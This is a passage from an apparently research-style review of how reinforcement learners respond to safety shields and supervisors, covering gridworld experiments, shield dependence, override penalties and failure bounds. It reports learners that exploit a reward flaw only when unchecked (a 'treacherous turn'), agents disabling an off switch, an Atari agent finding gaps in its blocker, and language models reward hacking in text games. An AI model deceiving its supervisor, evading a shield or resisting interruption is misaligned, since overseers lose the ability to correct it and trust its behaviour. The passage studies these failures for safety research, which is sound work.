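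Q-learning, virtual Sarsa and empirical Sarsa all chose reality at first, completed the task and earned close to 2, because the program happened to break ties in favor of the intended actions. Further training moved them to policies that exploited the flaw and earned less. The supervisor didn't cause this change in Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, since the same reward function would have led to the same policy without a supervisor.

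Empirical Sarsa also tries to exploit the flaw, but its value estimate for reality includes the effect of the forced abort. It therefore chooses simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploits the flaw there for a reward of 1.

The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest reward, although it needed orders of magnitude more data. This policy gives up 1 point in simulation, where the supervisor is checking, and gains 3 in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare it to a "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for when an AI system cooperates until it can safely stop. The supervisor's log would contain almost no overrides, so this learner's attempt rate would look very low.

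Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward function obvious. This holds only if someone reads the log and repairs the reward function. Without the supervisor, all four trained policies would exploit the flaw, so supervision didn't remove the harmful disposition from any of them.

Suppose the supervisor instead checked the proposal made in reality and forced an abort whenever that proposal was to exploit the flaw. Exploiting would then earn −3 and completing the task would earn 2, so a reward maximizer would learn to complete it. Q-learning would keep proposing the exploit. A learner that adapts to its shield can therefore learn the safe behavior, but it can learn to deceive the shield instead if that earns more reward. A learner that ignores the shield learns neither, and its flaw stays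 visible.

### The off switch and the whisky

The same trade-off appears in two tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grid games for testing safety problems. In the off-switch game, a learner loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. On the way it must cross a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the episode ends at 100 steps. The learner can disable the interruption by taking a short detour to press a button. Pressing the button earns more on average, but the designers want the learner to leave it alone.

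In the whisky game, the learner can earn 5 extra points by drinking a flask of whisky on its way to a gold coin worth 50. After it drinks, 90% of its moves are random, so it takes much longer to reach the coin. The designers want it to walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt ran their four learners on slightly modified versions of both games:

| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
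|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

Each learner gets one game right and the other wrong because its learning rule treats an operator's interruption and a drunken stumble alike. Mathematically, both are cases in which the executed action differs from the proposed one, so a rule that ignores one also ignores the other. The result for virtual Sarsa in the off-switch game is less certain than the table suggests, because individual runs fluctuated between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute the fluctuation to the fixed learning rate they used in that game.

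Leike and colleagues had seen a similar split between two neural-network learners. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, did not. In the whisky game, Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version with Sarsa's update rule learned not to. They attributed the split to the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning. An off-policy algorithm learns which policy would be best if it could follow it without interference, so repeated interference makes little difference to what it learns. An on-policy algorithm learns the value of what it actually does, including any interruptions.

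Virtual Sarsa doesn't fit this explanation, because it is on-policy yet behaves like Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong had already proved that ordinary Sarsa is not safely interruptible but that a variant they called Safe Sarsa is. Safe Sarsa makes the same change as virtual Sarsa, valuing the next state by an action drawn from the uninterrupted policy. Langlois and Everitt conclude that an algorithm's behavior depends on the objective it is solving for. "On-policy" and "off-policy" are therefore poor guides to how a learner will respond to a shield.

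### Which action goes into the training data

A shield leaves even Q-learning unaffected only if the data record the action actually taken. To get their result, Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code so that when the interruption turned a proposed move left into a move up, Rainbow learned from the move up. If the data had recorded "left", the algorithm would have learned that moving left from that cell often fails. It would then have learned the interruption as part of how the warehouse works, and pressing the button would have been a good way to avoid it.

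Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can exploit this. If the data record the learner's proposed moves after it drinks the whisky, rather than the random moves that replace them, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. A designer could record proposed actions in the whisky game and executed actions in the off-switch game, and get the desired behavior in both. This works only when the override depends only on the current state and what the policy does there, so it wouldn't work for a supervisor who runs the policy somewhere else first.

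For the docking network, recording the proposed action alters reinforcement in the way Markgraf and colleagues warn about, while recording the executed action leaves the value of full thrust unchanged.

### How far the theory reaches

The convergence proofs for the three table-based rules assume that every action is executed in every state infinitely often. A shield that always blocks an action breaks this assumption. The table entry for that action never changes, so whether the learner keeps proposing it depends on the entry's initial value. Langlois and Everitt acknowledge that random exploration doesn't guarantee enough variety when something else can modify the actions.

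Orseau and Armstrong deal with this by requiring interruptions to fail occasionally. In one of their schedules, the failure rate falls as one over the square root of the number of visits to a state. With the constant in their formula set to 1, interruptions would still fail 1% of the time after 10,000 visits. That may be acceptable when a failure only means that a robot gets wet, but nobody would design a shield against crashes to fail on purpose. The theory therefore applies best to shields that sometimes fail, because a near-perfect shield blocks the experience Q-learning needs to learn that an action is dangerous.

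The proofs also assume a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A neural network generalizes, so a correction in one state can change its proposals in others. A2C and Rainbow use neural networks and behaved as the theory predicts, but the games were tiny. In a richer setting, the Atari agent found the gaps in its blocker, which shows that a network can learn to get around a shield.

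#### Shields that respond to the policy

A supervisor who tests a policy before letting it act creates a further difficulty, because the reward for an action then depends on what the policy would do in other situations. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, using the example of a driverless car that other drivers cut off because they know it is cautious. They proved that a learner which estimates the value of each action accurately, and eventually always picks the best, can converge only to a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one whose every action is the best available given that the learner is following that policy. In some situations such a learner can't converge at all.

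In Simulation-Oversight, the theorem rules out both the deceptive and the intended policy for such a learner, because in simulation, exploiting the flaw always gives 1 more reward than completing the task. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites results like these as a reason to develop methods that evaluate policies more directly. Such methods should improve performance, but in Simulation-Oversight the only learner that evaluated whole policies was also the only one that learned to deceive its supervisor.

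#### What this implies for language models

Developers often train language models with *policy-gradient* methods, which match none of the four rules exactly. The model attempts a task, and the algorithm then adjusts the probability of each action in the attempt according to how far the reward R exceeded some baseline b:

change in weights ∝ (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s).

In a widely used version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and their average reward serves as the baseline.

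In one additional experiment, Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method. The learner chose among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and the override favored whichever options the learner's policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa settled on the best option, as if there were no override, and earned −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst option, which the override then avoided, and earned 0.55. REINFORCE ended up divided between the options worth 1 and 0, with an expected reward of −0.54. Langlois and Everitt left an explanation to future work. Leike and colleagues class policy-gradient methods as not safely interruptible. A2C, which learned to press the button, is a policy-gradient method.

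The rest of the comparison is inferred from the formula and has not been tested. If the data record the model's own proposals, policy-gradient training most resembles reward maximization, because the update depends on the reward for the whole attempt, including the effects of any overrides. Training then makes an unsafe proposal less likely if the override lowers the reward, but more likely if the override leads to a safe outcome with high reward.

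The resemblance is incomplete, because the formula credits only actions within the same attempt. In Simulation-Oversight, completing the task in simulation helps only in other attempts, when the supervisor checks the policy. A policy-gradient learner would therefore probably behave like empirical Sarsa and move to simulation to exploit the flaw there. Deception becomes possible when the shield reads something the model writes during the same attempt, such as its reasoning. Language models trained against monitors are in this situation.

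If the data instead record the shield's replacement as the model's own choice, the update can reinforce the behavior that the shield blocked. Suppose the supervisor forces an abort and the algorithm assigns the −3 penalty to aborting, which the model never proposed. With no baseline, the update makes aborting less likely and shifts probability toward the other actions, especially the one that was already most likely. If that action is the exploit, the model becomes more likely to propose it again. A baseline reduces this effect when aborts are common, because −3 is then close to the average reward.

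Language models also explore much less than the proofs require. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the grid games to text and used GRPO to train Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them, excluding the off-switch game. In a boat race that rewards crossing each arrow tile in the right direction, the models learned to step back and forth over a single tile and never tried a full lap. In another game, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. When a prompt encouraged the model to explore, it moved to the shortcut later but still did so. A small training bonus for randomness made no difference to the exploits, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

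Çağatan and Zhao tried the off-switch game on larger models without training them. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a near-perfect safety score because it walked straight into the interruption cell and didn't press the button. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the cell for an object to collect, and after the interruption it concluded that the object "must have been picked up". Its apparent indifference to being shut down came from misreading the map, so the score is weak evidence about what it would do if it understood the off switch.

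## Do agents trained behind a shield come to need it?

Some agents trained behind a shield come to need it. When researchers switch it off, these agents fail at tasks they had mastered, while others carry on as before. Much of the difference depends on whether an override reduced the agent's reward during training. If it didn't, an unsafe proposal can earn exactly as much reward as a safe one.

### Action aliasing

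Suppose an agent's action is a single number. Any number up to 1 is safe, and the reward equals the number the system carries out. A projection shield replaces anything above 1 with 1, so proposals of 1, 2 and 5 all lead to the same action and reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. Once the agent's proposals are above 1, the reward provides no signal to lower them. If training ends with the agent proposing 5, it will carry out 5 when the shield is off.

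Exploration makes the problem worse. A learner that explores proposes numbers scattered around an average. If the proposals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a learner with an average of 1 earns about 0.60 per action, because half its proposals fall short of 1. With an average of 2 it earns about 0.92, and with an average of 5 almost exactly 1. The reward therefore pushes the average deeper into the unsafe range, where the shield turns nearly every proposal into the best safe action. Without the shield, crashes or other losses would normally push the average back down.

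The usual remedy is an override penalty. Here is what each proposal earns with no penalty, with a flat deduction of 0.1 per override, and with a deduction of 0.1 for each unit the shield has to correct:

| Proposal | Executed action | No penalty | Flat penalty | Penalty per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Both penalties make the safe proposal the best one. But under the flat penalty, 2 and 5 score the same, so an agent that proposes 5 and tries only nearby numbers can't tell which way to move. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with proportional penalties often outperformed those with flat penalties or none.

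The size of the penalty matters too. If the agent pays c per unit corrected and keeps exploring, its average proposal settles where

P(proposal < 1) = c × P(proposal > 1).

With c = 0.1 and the same bell curve, the average settles at about 2.3, which is still unsafe. With c = 1 it settles at exactly 1. With c = 10 it settles at about −0.3, well inside the safe range, and the agent gives up reward to stay there. The three averages approach 1 only as exploration fades.

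### In the environment or in the policy

Engineers usually treat a projection shield as part of the environment. The training algorithm receives the agent's proposal and the outcome, and has to infer the shield's effect from the data. Many algorithms use a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return from each possible proposal, then shift the policy toward proposals with higher predictions. The correct prediction is the same for every proposal above the safety limit, so a perfect critic provides no direction there. An imperfect critic's predictions differ between these proposals, and the differences sometimes help by accident.

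Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the flat critic with a simulated four-rotor drone that has to stay balanced. After 50 updates, the agent's proposed actions were still outside the safe range, and even after the shield corrected them, they were not the best safe actions.

Engineers can instead build the projection into the policy as the network's last layer. The algorithm can then calculate how the executed action would change if the earlier layers' output changed slightly. In the one-number example, moving a proposal from 5 to 4.9 doesn't change the executed action, so the update is zero. With several thrusters, the signal disappears only in the direction that crosses the safety limit, and the agent can still learn to move along that limit. Switching off this kind of shield removes the layer that made the policy's actions safe.

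Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the shield is part of the environment or part of the policy. For algorithms such as A2C, which draws actions at random and estimates only how good each state is, even the updates are identical. The two designs differed in practice for TD3, whose policy always gives the same action in the same situation. TD3 got clearly higher returns with the shield in the environment on three of four tasks: flying the quadrotor, managing a building's energy use and steering around obstacles. Some runs with the shield in the policy never converged.

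Adding a penalty for corrections fixed most of these failures. The best penalized version of the in-policy design matched or beat the penalized environment design, though it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. But penalties slightly lowered A2C's return in the obstacle task, where the shortest safe route passes close to danger.

### What changes when the log records the correction

Another possible remedy is to log the executed action instead of the proposed one. A learner that estimates the value of each action then gets no evidence about a proposal of 5, so its estimate for 5 is whatever the network happens to extrapolate, as with full thrust in the docking example.

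For a policy-gradient learner with average proposal μ and standard deviation σ, each logged action a shifts the average in proportion to

(R − b)(a − μ) / σ²,

where R is the reward and b the baseline. If the log contains proposals that are all above the limit, R is always 1 and the deviations a − μ cancel out, so the average stays where it is. If the log contains executed actions and the average is 5, then a − μ is always −4. The learner moves toward the shield's action when the reward beats the baseline, and away from it when the reward falls short.

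On-policy algorithms also assume that the current policy chose the logged actions, but here the shield chose them. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) therefore argue in *Safety Filtering While Training* that on-policy algorithms must store the action the policy proposed, while off-policy algorithms can store either that action or the shield's.

### Switching the shield off in 880 agents

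Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to measure how often dependence develops. They used PPO, an on-policy algorithm, and SAC, an off-policy one, on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking it in three. The docking agents trained with simplex or projection shields. Each type came in an explicit version, with a safe region that engineers defined in advance, and an implicit version, which simulated a backup controller to find out whether a state was safe. The researchers compared five ways of training:

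| Configuration | Shield in training? | Logged action | Penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Proposal | None |
| Baseline with punishment | No | Proposal | For breaking a safety limit |
| Shield only | Yes | Proposal | None |
| Shield with penalty | Yes | Proposal | For each override |
| Corrected action | Yes | Executed action | None |

This came to 88 combinations. They trained each one ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, and tested every finished agent with the shield on and off. The main comparison covers PPO agents with the implicit simplex shield:

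| Task | Override penalty? | Success, shield on | Success, shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pendulum | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2D docking | No | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 2D docking | Yes | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 3D docking | No | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3D docking | Yes | 0.89 | 0.92 |

To the question of whether agents become dependent, Hamilton and colleagues answer "Sometimes."

The pendulum agents had little opportunity to become dependent on the shield. Their reward is highest when the pendulum is upright, which is also the safe position, and by the end of training the shield no longer had to step in. The exception was PPO trained on corrected actions. Its return fell from 851 to 307 out of a possible 1,000 when the shield was off, and the pendulum left the safe range after an average of 65 steps instead of lasting all 200. SAC, an off-policy algorithm, scored about 985 with or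 without the shield. On the docking tasks, PPO agents trained on corrected actions almost never docked, even with the shield on.

#### How much is chance

Not every agent in the affected groups became dependent. Hamilton and colleagues attribute the difference to the random seed and expect other seeds would have produced other dependent agents. Their averages don't show how many agents became dependent. A success rate of 0.34 could mean that three or four agents dock nearly every time, or that all ten dock about a third of the time.

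The baseline agents show roughly how much results vary by chance. In 2D docking, each of the four shields had its own baseline group of ten PPO agents trained without a shield. With the shield off, these groups docked 47%, 37%, 27% and 20% of the time, even though their training conditions were described as the same. A difference of 20 points between two groups of ten therefore means little. The fall from 0.92 to 0.34 is much more convincing because both figures come from the same agents, with the shield on and then off.

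#### Did the shield cause the dependence?

Hamilton and colleagues' baseline agents had never trained with a shield, yet the group tested with the implicit simplex shield docked 73% of the time with it and 27% without it. By the researchers' own test, these agents need the shield too. This also raises doubts about their claim that dependence can form only in agents that train with a shield.

Without the shield, the shield-only agents docked 34% of the time, while the four baseline groups averaged 33%. In this comparison, training behind the shield greatly improved performance with the shield on, but without it, the agents did about as badly as agents trained the ordinary way.

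A safety penalty in the reward made the clearest difference to how agents behaved without a shield. In 2D docking, all eight PPO groups in the baseline and shield-only configurations broke the speed limit on more than 100 steps per flight when tested without a shield. The four groups that trained without a shield but were punished for breaking the limit did so on about one step per flight, and they docked 68% to 93% of the time. But they had to speed during training to learn this, which a shield is meant to prevent.

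The override penalty is meant to teach the same lesson safely, but it was only 0.001 per step, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. In one group of agents trained with this penalty and an explicit projection shield, the shield was still intervening on about 199 of 512 steps per flight, for a total penalty of 0.2. Docking success understates the effect of turning the shield off, because it depends only on the speed at the end of the flight. It fell only from 93% to 80%, but the agents broke the speed limit on about 153 of 391 steps along the way. Their average return, which includes deductions for speeding, fell from 1.8 to −15.3.

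The same small penalty worked well with the explicit simplex shield. Agents trained this way needed about one override per flight and performed equally well without the shield. Hamilton and colleagues recommend this type of shield for training. They think it helps because it intervenes only at the last moment, which leaves the agent more room to explore. Aliasing may also matter, since a projection shield gives a speeding agent the action closest to the one it proposed, while a simplex shield switches to a cruder backup.

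Hamilton and colleagues also report that dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC. The evidence is thin, because SAC agents hardly ever docked, with or without the shield. The docking tasks' designers had chosen the reward values with PPO in mind. But many SAC agents earned much lower returns without the shield. In 2D docking with the implicit simplex shield and no penalty, their average return fell from 0.5 to −49.

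### How large the penalty has to be

Hamilton and colleagues left the size of the penalty to future work, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied it directly. They used PPO to train a simulated quadrotor to fly a figure eight. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path perfectly would have been unsafe. The penalty was a weight multiplied by the square of the shield's correction. They trained each version five times and tested it with the shield on and off. The maximum return was 250, and the returns below don't include any penalties:

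| Training | Return, shield on | Return, shield off |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Shield, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Shield, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Shield, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Shield, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The pattern resembles the one-number example. A small penalty leaves the agent almost helpless without its shield, while a very large one makes it independent but lowers its return. A developer who looked only at shielded results would choose a penalty weight of 1, which gives the best shielded score but makes the agent severely dependent on the shield. A weight of 10 lowers the return by 1.6% and removes the dependence on average, although unshielded returns at that weight still varied widely.

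The return measures only how closely the drone follows its path. With the shield off, the drones in every group broke the safety limits, though less often when the penalty was larger. An agent can therefore still need its shield to stay safe after it no longer needs it to do the job. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume the shield will stay on, and write that dependence "is not a problem" in that case.

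### Agents that forget

The Atari agents trained by Saunders and colleagues also lost points for every blocked action, and at first this worked well. In Pong, about one observation in 166 involved an attempted catastrophe while a human was doing the blocking, compared with about one in 100,000 after 200,000 frames. But the attempts never stopped, even after the agent had mastered the game.

The agent might have made these attempts because it chose its actions partly at random. Saunders and colleagues tested this by making it always take its most probable action while it kept learning. Attempts rose from 0.012 to 0.079 per episode, so only switching off learning had reduced them.

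This points to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses something it has learned as it trains on new data. Once the agent avoids the danger zone, its recent experience contains almost no penalties. Updates that improve other parts of its play can then erase what it learned about the danger, until it tries the forbidden move and relearns to avoid it. In an agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3. How dangerous such an agent is without its shield therefore depends heavily on when its weights are frozen.

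The shield didn't cause the forgetting, because agents that Saunders and colleagues trained with a large penalty for each catastrophe but no automatic blocker also kept causing catastrophes. For an agent that never stops learning, their solution is to leave the blocker on permanently. The Pong blocker was good enough for this, since it stopped every attempt even by an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the danger zone.

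In Road Runner, training reinforced the deaths that the blocker failed to recognize. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled examples among the blocker's 20,000 training frames, then retrained it. This repaired the blocker, but the agent's reward still favored dying. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 for an agent with no oversight.

### A proof that shielded training need not cost performance

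Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) don't see dependence on a shield as the defect it has seemed so far. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, they prove that under certain conditions, training behind a shield doesn't limit how well the shielded system can eventually perform.

The main condition is a *perfect* shield, which replaces every unsafe action the agent proposes with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action is safe if it keeps the system within the safe region, the largest region from which failure is always avoidable. The shield, the rewards and the way the world responds to actions must also stay the same over time. Rewards must be bounded, and every training episode must start inside the safe region.

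Under these conditions the agent never fails during training, and any algorithm that reliably converges on ordinary tasks of this kind also converges behind the shield. The third result concerns performance. Suppose training produces a policy π whose return behind the shield is within ε of the best possible. Then

return of π with the shield ≥ best return of any safe policy − ε.

The proof mainly uses two properties of a perfect shield. The shield never changes a safe policy's actions, so every safe policy earns the same return with or without it. And whatever an agent proposes, the actions that get past the shield amount to a safe policy. The best return behind the shield therefore equals the best return of any safe policy.

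The theorem is compatible with action aliasing. In the one-number example, the best safe return is 1, and an agent that proposes 5 behind the shield earns 1, so it is optimal in the theorem's sense. The guarantee covers the policy and shield together, so Oh and colleagues advise developers to deploy the same pair they trained. They do not claim that the policy would be safe by itself.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. A more cautious shield that cut every proposal to 0.8 would limit the return to 0.8 however long the agent trained. The performance guarantee also assumes that training gets close to the best policy, which nobody can promise for a large neural network. Aliasing can keep an agent from getting that close, which is why an override penalty can improve results in practice even though the theorem doesn't require one.

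Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks: reaching a goal without hitting pillars, and driving fast around a circle inside a walled area. Computing a perfect shield was impractical, so they trained two approximate ones. One simulated the consequences of each proposed action before allowing it, and the car never broke a safety rule during training across five seeds. The other relied on a learned estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a shield. Agents trained with either shield achieved a final return that matched or exceeded that of agents trained without one.

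### Robots that learn to work with their shield

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to two-player games and applies the method to four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's touchdown line first, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a shield against an opponent trying to make the robot fail. They then trained the robots to play behind that shield, with no penalty when it overrode them.

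In simulation, these robots won 76.5% of their games and avoided safety violations in 90.0%. The researchers also trained robots with four other safety methods and no shield, then added the same shield at test time. Those robots became safer, avoiding violations in 84% to 92% of games, but none won more than 54%. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the shield reduced the win rate for three of the four methods. The best of them fell from 68% to 46%.

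Wu and colleagues explain that robots trained behind the shield learn to "cooperate with the filter" by avoiding tactics that trigger needless overrides. Robots trained without it repeatedly proposed unsafe actions, and the corrections disrupted their play. Similarly, the quadrotor trained without a shield lost about 10% of its return when the researchers added one. Agents adapt to the conditions they train in, so adding a shield after training can hurt performance, as can removing one.

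How cooperation affects the bare policy is less clear. A robot might avoid overrides by proposing safer actions or by relying on the shield to brake at the right moment. Wu and colleagues observed that feints and sudden turns appeared earlier in training with the shield, which they attribute to the shield braking or steadying the robot near danger. They report no tests of these robots with the shield removed, so their results don't separate the two explanations. Against a human opponent, the robot succeeded in seven of ten trials as attacker and seven of ten as defender, and avoided violations in eight and nine, respectively.

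Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, use a similar design for a humanoid robot with 29 joints that must not touch a person standing nearby. The policy receives only the task reward, and a separate network adjusts the policy's actions. In a simulated walking test, the robot stayed safe 99.95% of the time and kept 97% of the return it would have earned without the shield. After a strong push, the robot gives up its balance and falls away from the person. Zhang and colleagues cite the theorem by Oh and colleagues but note that it doesn't guarantee their robot's safety, because the robot's shield is a learned approximation.

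This design puts knowledge of danger in the shield. The shield learns from a large store of past experience that includes old unsafe moments, partly to prevent the forgetting seen in Pong. The task policy learns only from recent experience and isn't penalized when the shield overrides it. Its reward doesn't include protecting the person, so there is little reason to expect it to fall in a way that protects them without the shield.

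### What each side counts as success

Hamilton and colleagues judge a training method by how well the agent performs with the shield off, while Oh and colleagues, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues judge the agent and shield together. The same agents can rank differently on the two tests. In 2D docking with the implicit simplex shield, agents trained with only the shield succeeded 92% of the time with it on, compared with 73% for agents that were also penalized. With the shield off, the penalized agents did better, succeeding 46% of the time compared with 34%.

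Judging the agent and shield together makes sense if the shield will always be on and won't change. Suppose an agent has learned to propose 5 because the shield turns it into 1, and an engineer then installs a stricter shield that stops the task after any unsafe proposal. The agent now fails every time, even though it has never been without a shield. An agent that had learned to propose 1 would perform as before.

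If the shield is imperfect, how often an agent attempts unsafe commands matters too. The shield-only docking agents triggered about 137 overrides per flight, on 28% of their steps. If the shield missed 1% of the unsafe commands behind those overrides, more than one would get through per flight. Agents trained without a shield but with a penalty for speeding triggered about 0.6 overrides per flight when tested with the same shield. At the same miss rate, an unsafe command would get through about once in 160 flights.

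## When can the shield be taken away after training?

Some shields can't be used after training. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, give the example of motion-capture equipment that prevents collisions but works only in its own laboratory. Other shields are too slow. For a simulated team of twenty robots, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, timed the joint safety calculation at 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the time available, compared with 0.6 milliseconds for each robot's own policy. Oh and colleagues advise developers to deploy the shield they trained with, but developers can't do that in these cases, so the model has to be safe without it.

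### Ending the episode at the first override

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, a method for training an agent behind a shield that will later be removed. It starts with a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. The backup must be safe from the agent's usual starting points, but it doesn't have to be good at the task.

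Before each action, the shield compares two estimates of the risk of eventual failure. Q(s, a) is the risk if the agent takes its proposed action a in state s and the backup then takes over. Q(s, μ) is the risk if the backup, μ, takes over immediately. The shield overrides the proposal when

Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ) > η,

where η is a threshold. If a proposal would raise the risk from 1% to 4% and the threshold is 2 percentage points, the shield steps in. If a crash is 90% likely whoever is in control, the difference is small and the shield lets the agent act. A shield that looked only at the total risk would keep intervening in that state, although its backup could do nothing useful.

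After an override, the backup steers the real system to safety, but in the training data the episode ends with the agent's own proposal and a penalty R. The agent therefore loses all the reward it could have earned later in the episode, on top of the penalty. This substitute problem removes action aliasing, because an unsafe proposal no longer earns the reward of the safe action that replaced it. It is also much harsher than the spacecraft-docking setup, which subtracted 0.001 per override and let the flight continue. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the substitute problem, and Wagener and colleagues used PPO.

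### What the guarantee promises

Suppose training produces a policy π whose expected return in the substitute problem is ε below the best possible. Let F(π) be the probability that the bare policy fails, and F(π′) the probability that it fails with the shield on. Wagener and colleagues prove that

F(π) ≤ F(π′) + ε / |R|.

The proof splits the bare policy's failures into two groups. In some, the policy never makes a proposal that the shield would have blocked. The shield would have changed nothing, so these failures are no more common without it. Every other failure follows at least one proposal that the shield would have blocked. If p is the probability of making such a proposal, then

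F(π) ≤ F(π′) + p.

The best policy in the substitute problem never triggers an override, and it earns at least as much task reward as π. So π falls short of it by at least |R| × p, which means p can't exceed ε/|R|. These probabilities discount later events, just as returns do.

With |R| = 1, a shielded failure rate of 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the policy without its shield fails with probability at most 0.03. But ε is measured in units of reward, so it can be large when returns are large. If the agent earns up to 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, its return can reach 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A shortfall of 1% of that return then gives ε = 1 and a bound of 1.01, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

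A larger penalty would tighten this bound, but it loosens another one, on performance. Take any other policy π*, such as the best safe one, and let p* be the probability that the shield would override it at some point. If J is the return in the real task, then

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ (|R| + 1/(1 − γ)) × p* + ε.

The first term appears because the shield closes off routes that π* would have used. Here are both bounds for ε = 1, a shielded failure rate of 0.01, γ = 0.99 and p* = 5%:

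| Penalty | Bound on bare failure probability | Bound on lost return, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 6.05 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 11 |

The table may overstate the benefit of a large penalty because it holds ε fixed. Very large penalties make the learning signal noisier, so training may end further from the best policy.

Developers rarely know ε, because they don't know the best possible return. They can instead measure p by freezing the policy, running it behind the shield, and counting the episodes with at least one override. If 2% of episodes include an override and 1% end in failure despite the shield, the bare policy should fail in at most about 3% of the same situations, apart from sampling error. This method requires no penalty and no assumption about how training went.

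The shielded failure rate needs measuring too, because the limit that Wagener and colleagues also derive for it can be too high to be informative. The limit includes the term η/(1 − γ). At the threshold they used for a simulated running robot (η = 0.2), that term alone is 20, while a failure rate can't exceed 1.

### States with no permitted action

The step from ε to p depends on the best policy being able to avoid all overrides. For that, the shield must permit at least one action in every state. Wagener and colleagues call a set of forbidden actions *partial* if it meets this condition.

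Their example of what goes wrong otherwise amounts to a choice between two doors. The right door is safe and gives no reward. The left door gives a reward of 1 but leads to a room whose only exit is fatal, so the shield always intervenes there. With a penalty of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, going left is worth 1 − 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5. The best policy in the substitute problem therefore goes left, and without the shield it always takes the fatal exit.

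A penalty above about 1 fixes this example, but no single penalty fixes every version of it. If the fatal exit is 500 steps away, discounting shrinks even a penalty of 100 to about 0.66, and the agent still does better by going left.

SAILR's own rule avoids the problem as long as the threshold isn't negative. The action with the lowest estimated risk is never riskier than handing over to the backup, so the shield always permits it. This may not hold if the backup can do things the agent can't, such as lifting a falling robot off the ground.

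Wagener and colleagues saw the difference in the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for speed. One part of its body has to stay between 0.4 and 1.0 units above the ground. They trained it behind two shields, with eight random seeds for each version. One was a simple heuristic that predicted the height one step ahead and intervened if the height would leave the range from 0.4 to 0.9. The other planned 16 steps ahead.

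The heuristic shield allowed no violations during training. When run without a shield, however, the policies trained with it were consistently unsafe, while those trained with the planning shield were consistently safe. Wagener and colleagues think the heuristic shield's forbidden set was not partial. A runner that is already falling may have no movement left that keeps it in range, and a shield that checks one step ahead detects this too late. This caused no violations in training because the override ended the episode first.

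A further experiment supports their explanation, though they did not check the forbidden set directly. When they varied the penalty, policies trained with the planning shield learned to be safe with any penalty above zero, while those trained with the heuristic shield needed a fairly large one. In both cases, larger penalties made the bare policy safer and lowered its return, as the two bounds suggest.

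### Withdrawing help in stages

Turchetta and colleagues compare their method to teaching a child to ride a bicycle, with training wheels first, then an adult running alongside, then only knee pads. An automatic teacher rescues the learner, or student, whenever it gets too close to danger. A rescue costs the student no reward, but the teacher limits how many rescues and failures the student may have per episode on average. Call these limits τ and κ₁, and let κ be the number of failures that are acceptable without a teacher. If

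τ + κ₁ ≤ κ,

then any student that stays within the teacher's limits is safe enough alone. The reasoning resembles SAILR's. Without the teacher, a student can fail only where the teacher used to rescue it or where the teacher couldn't.

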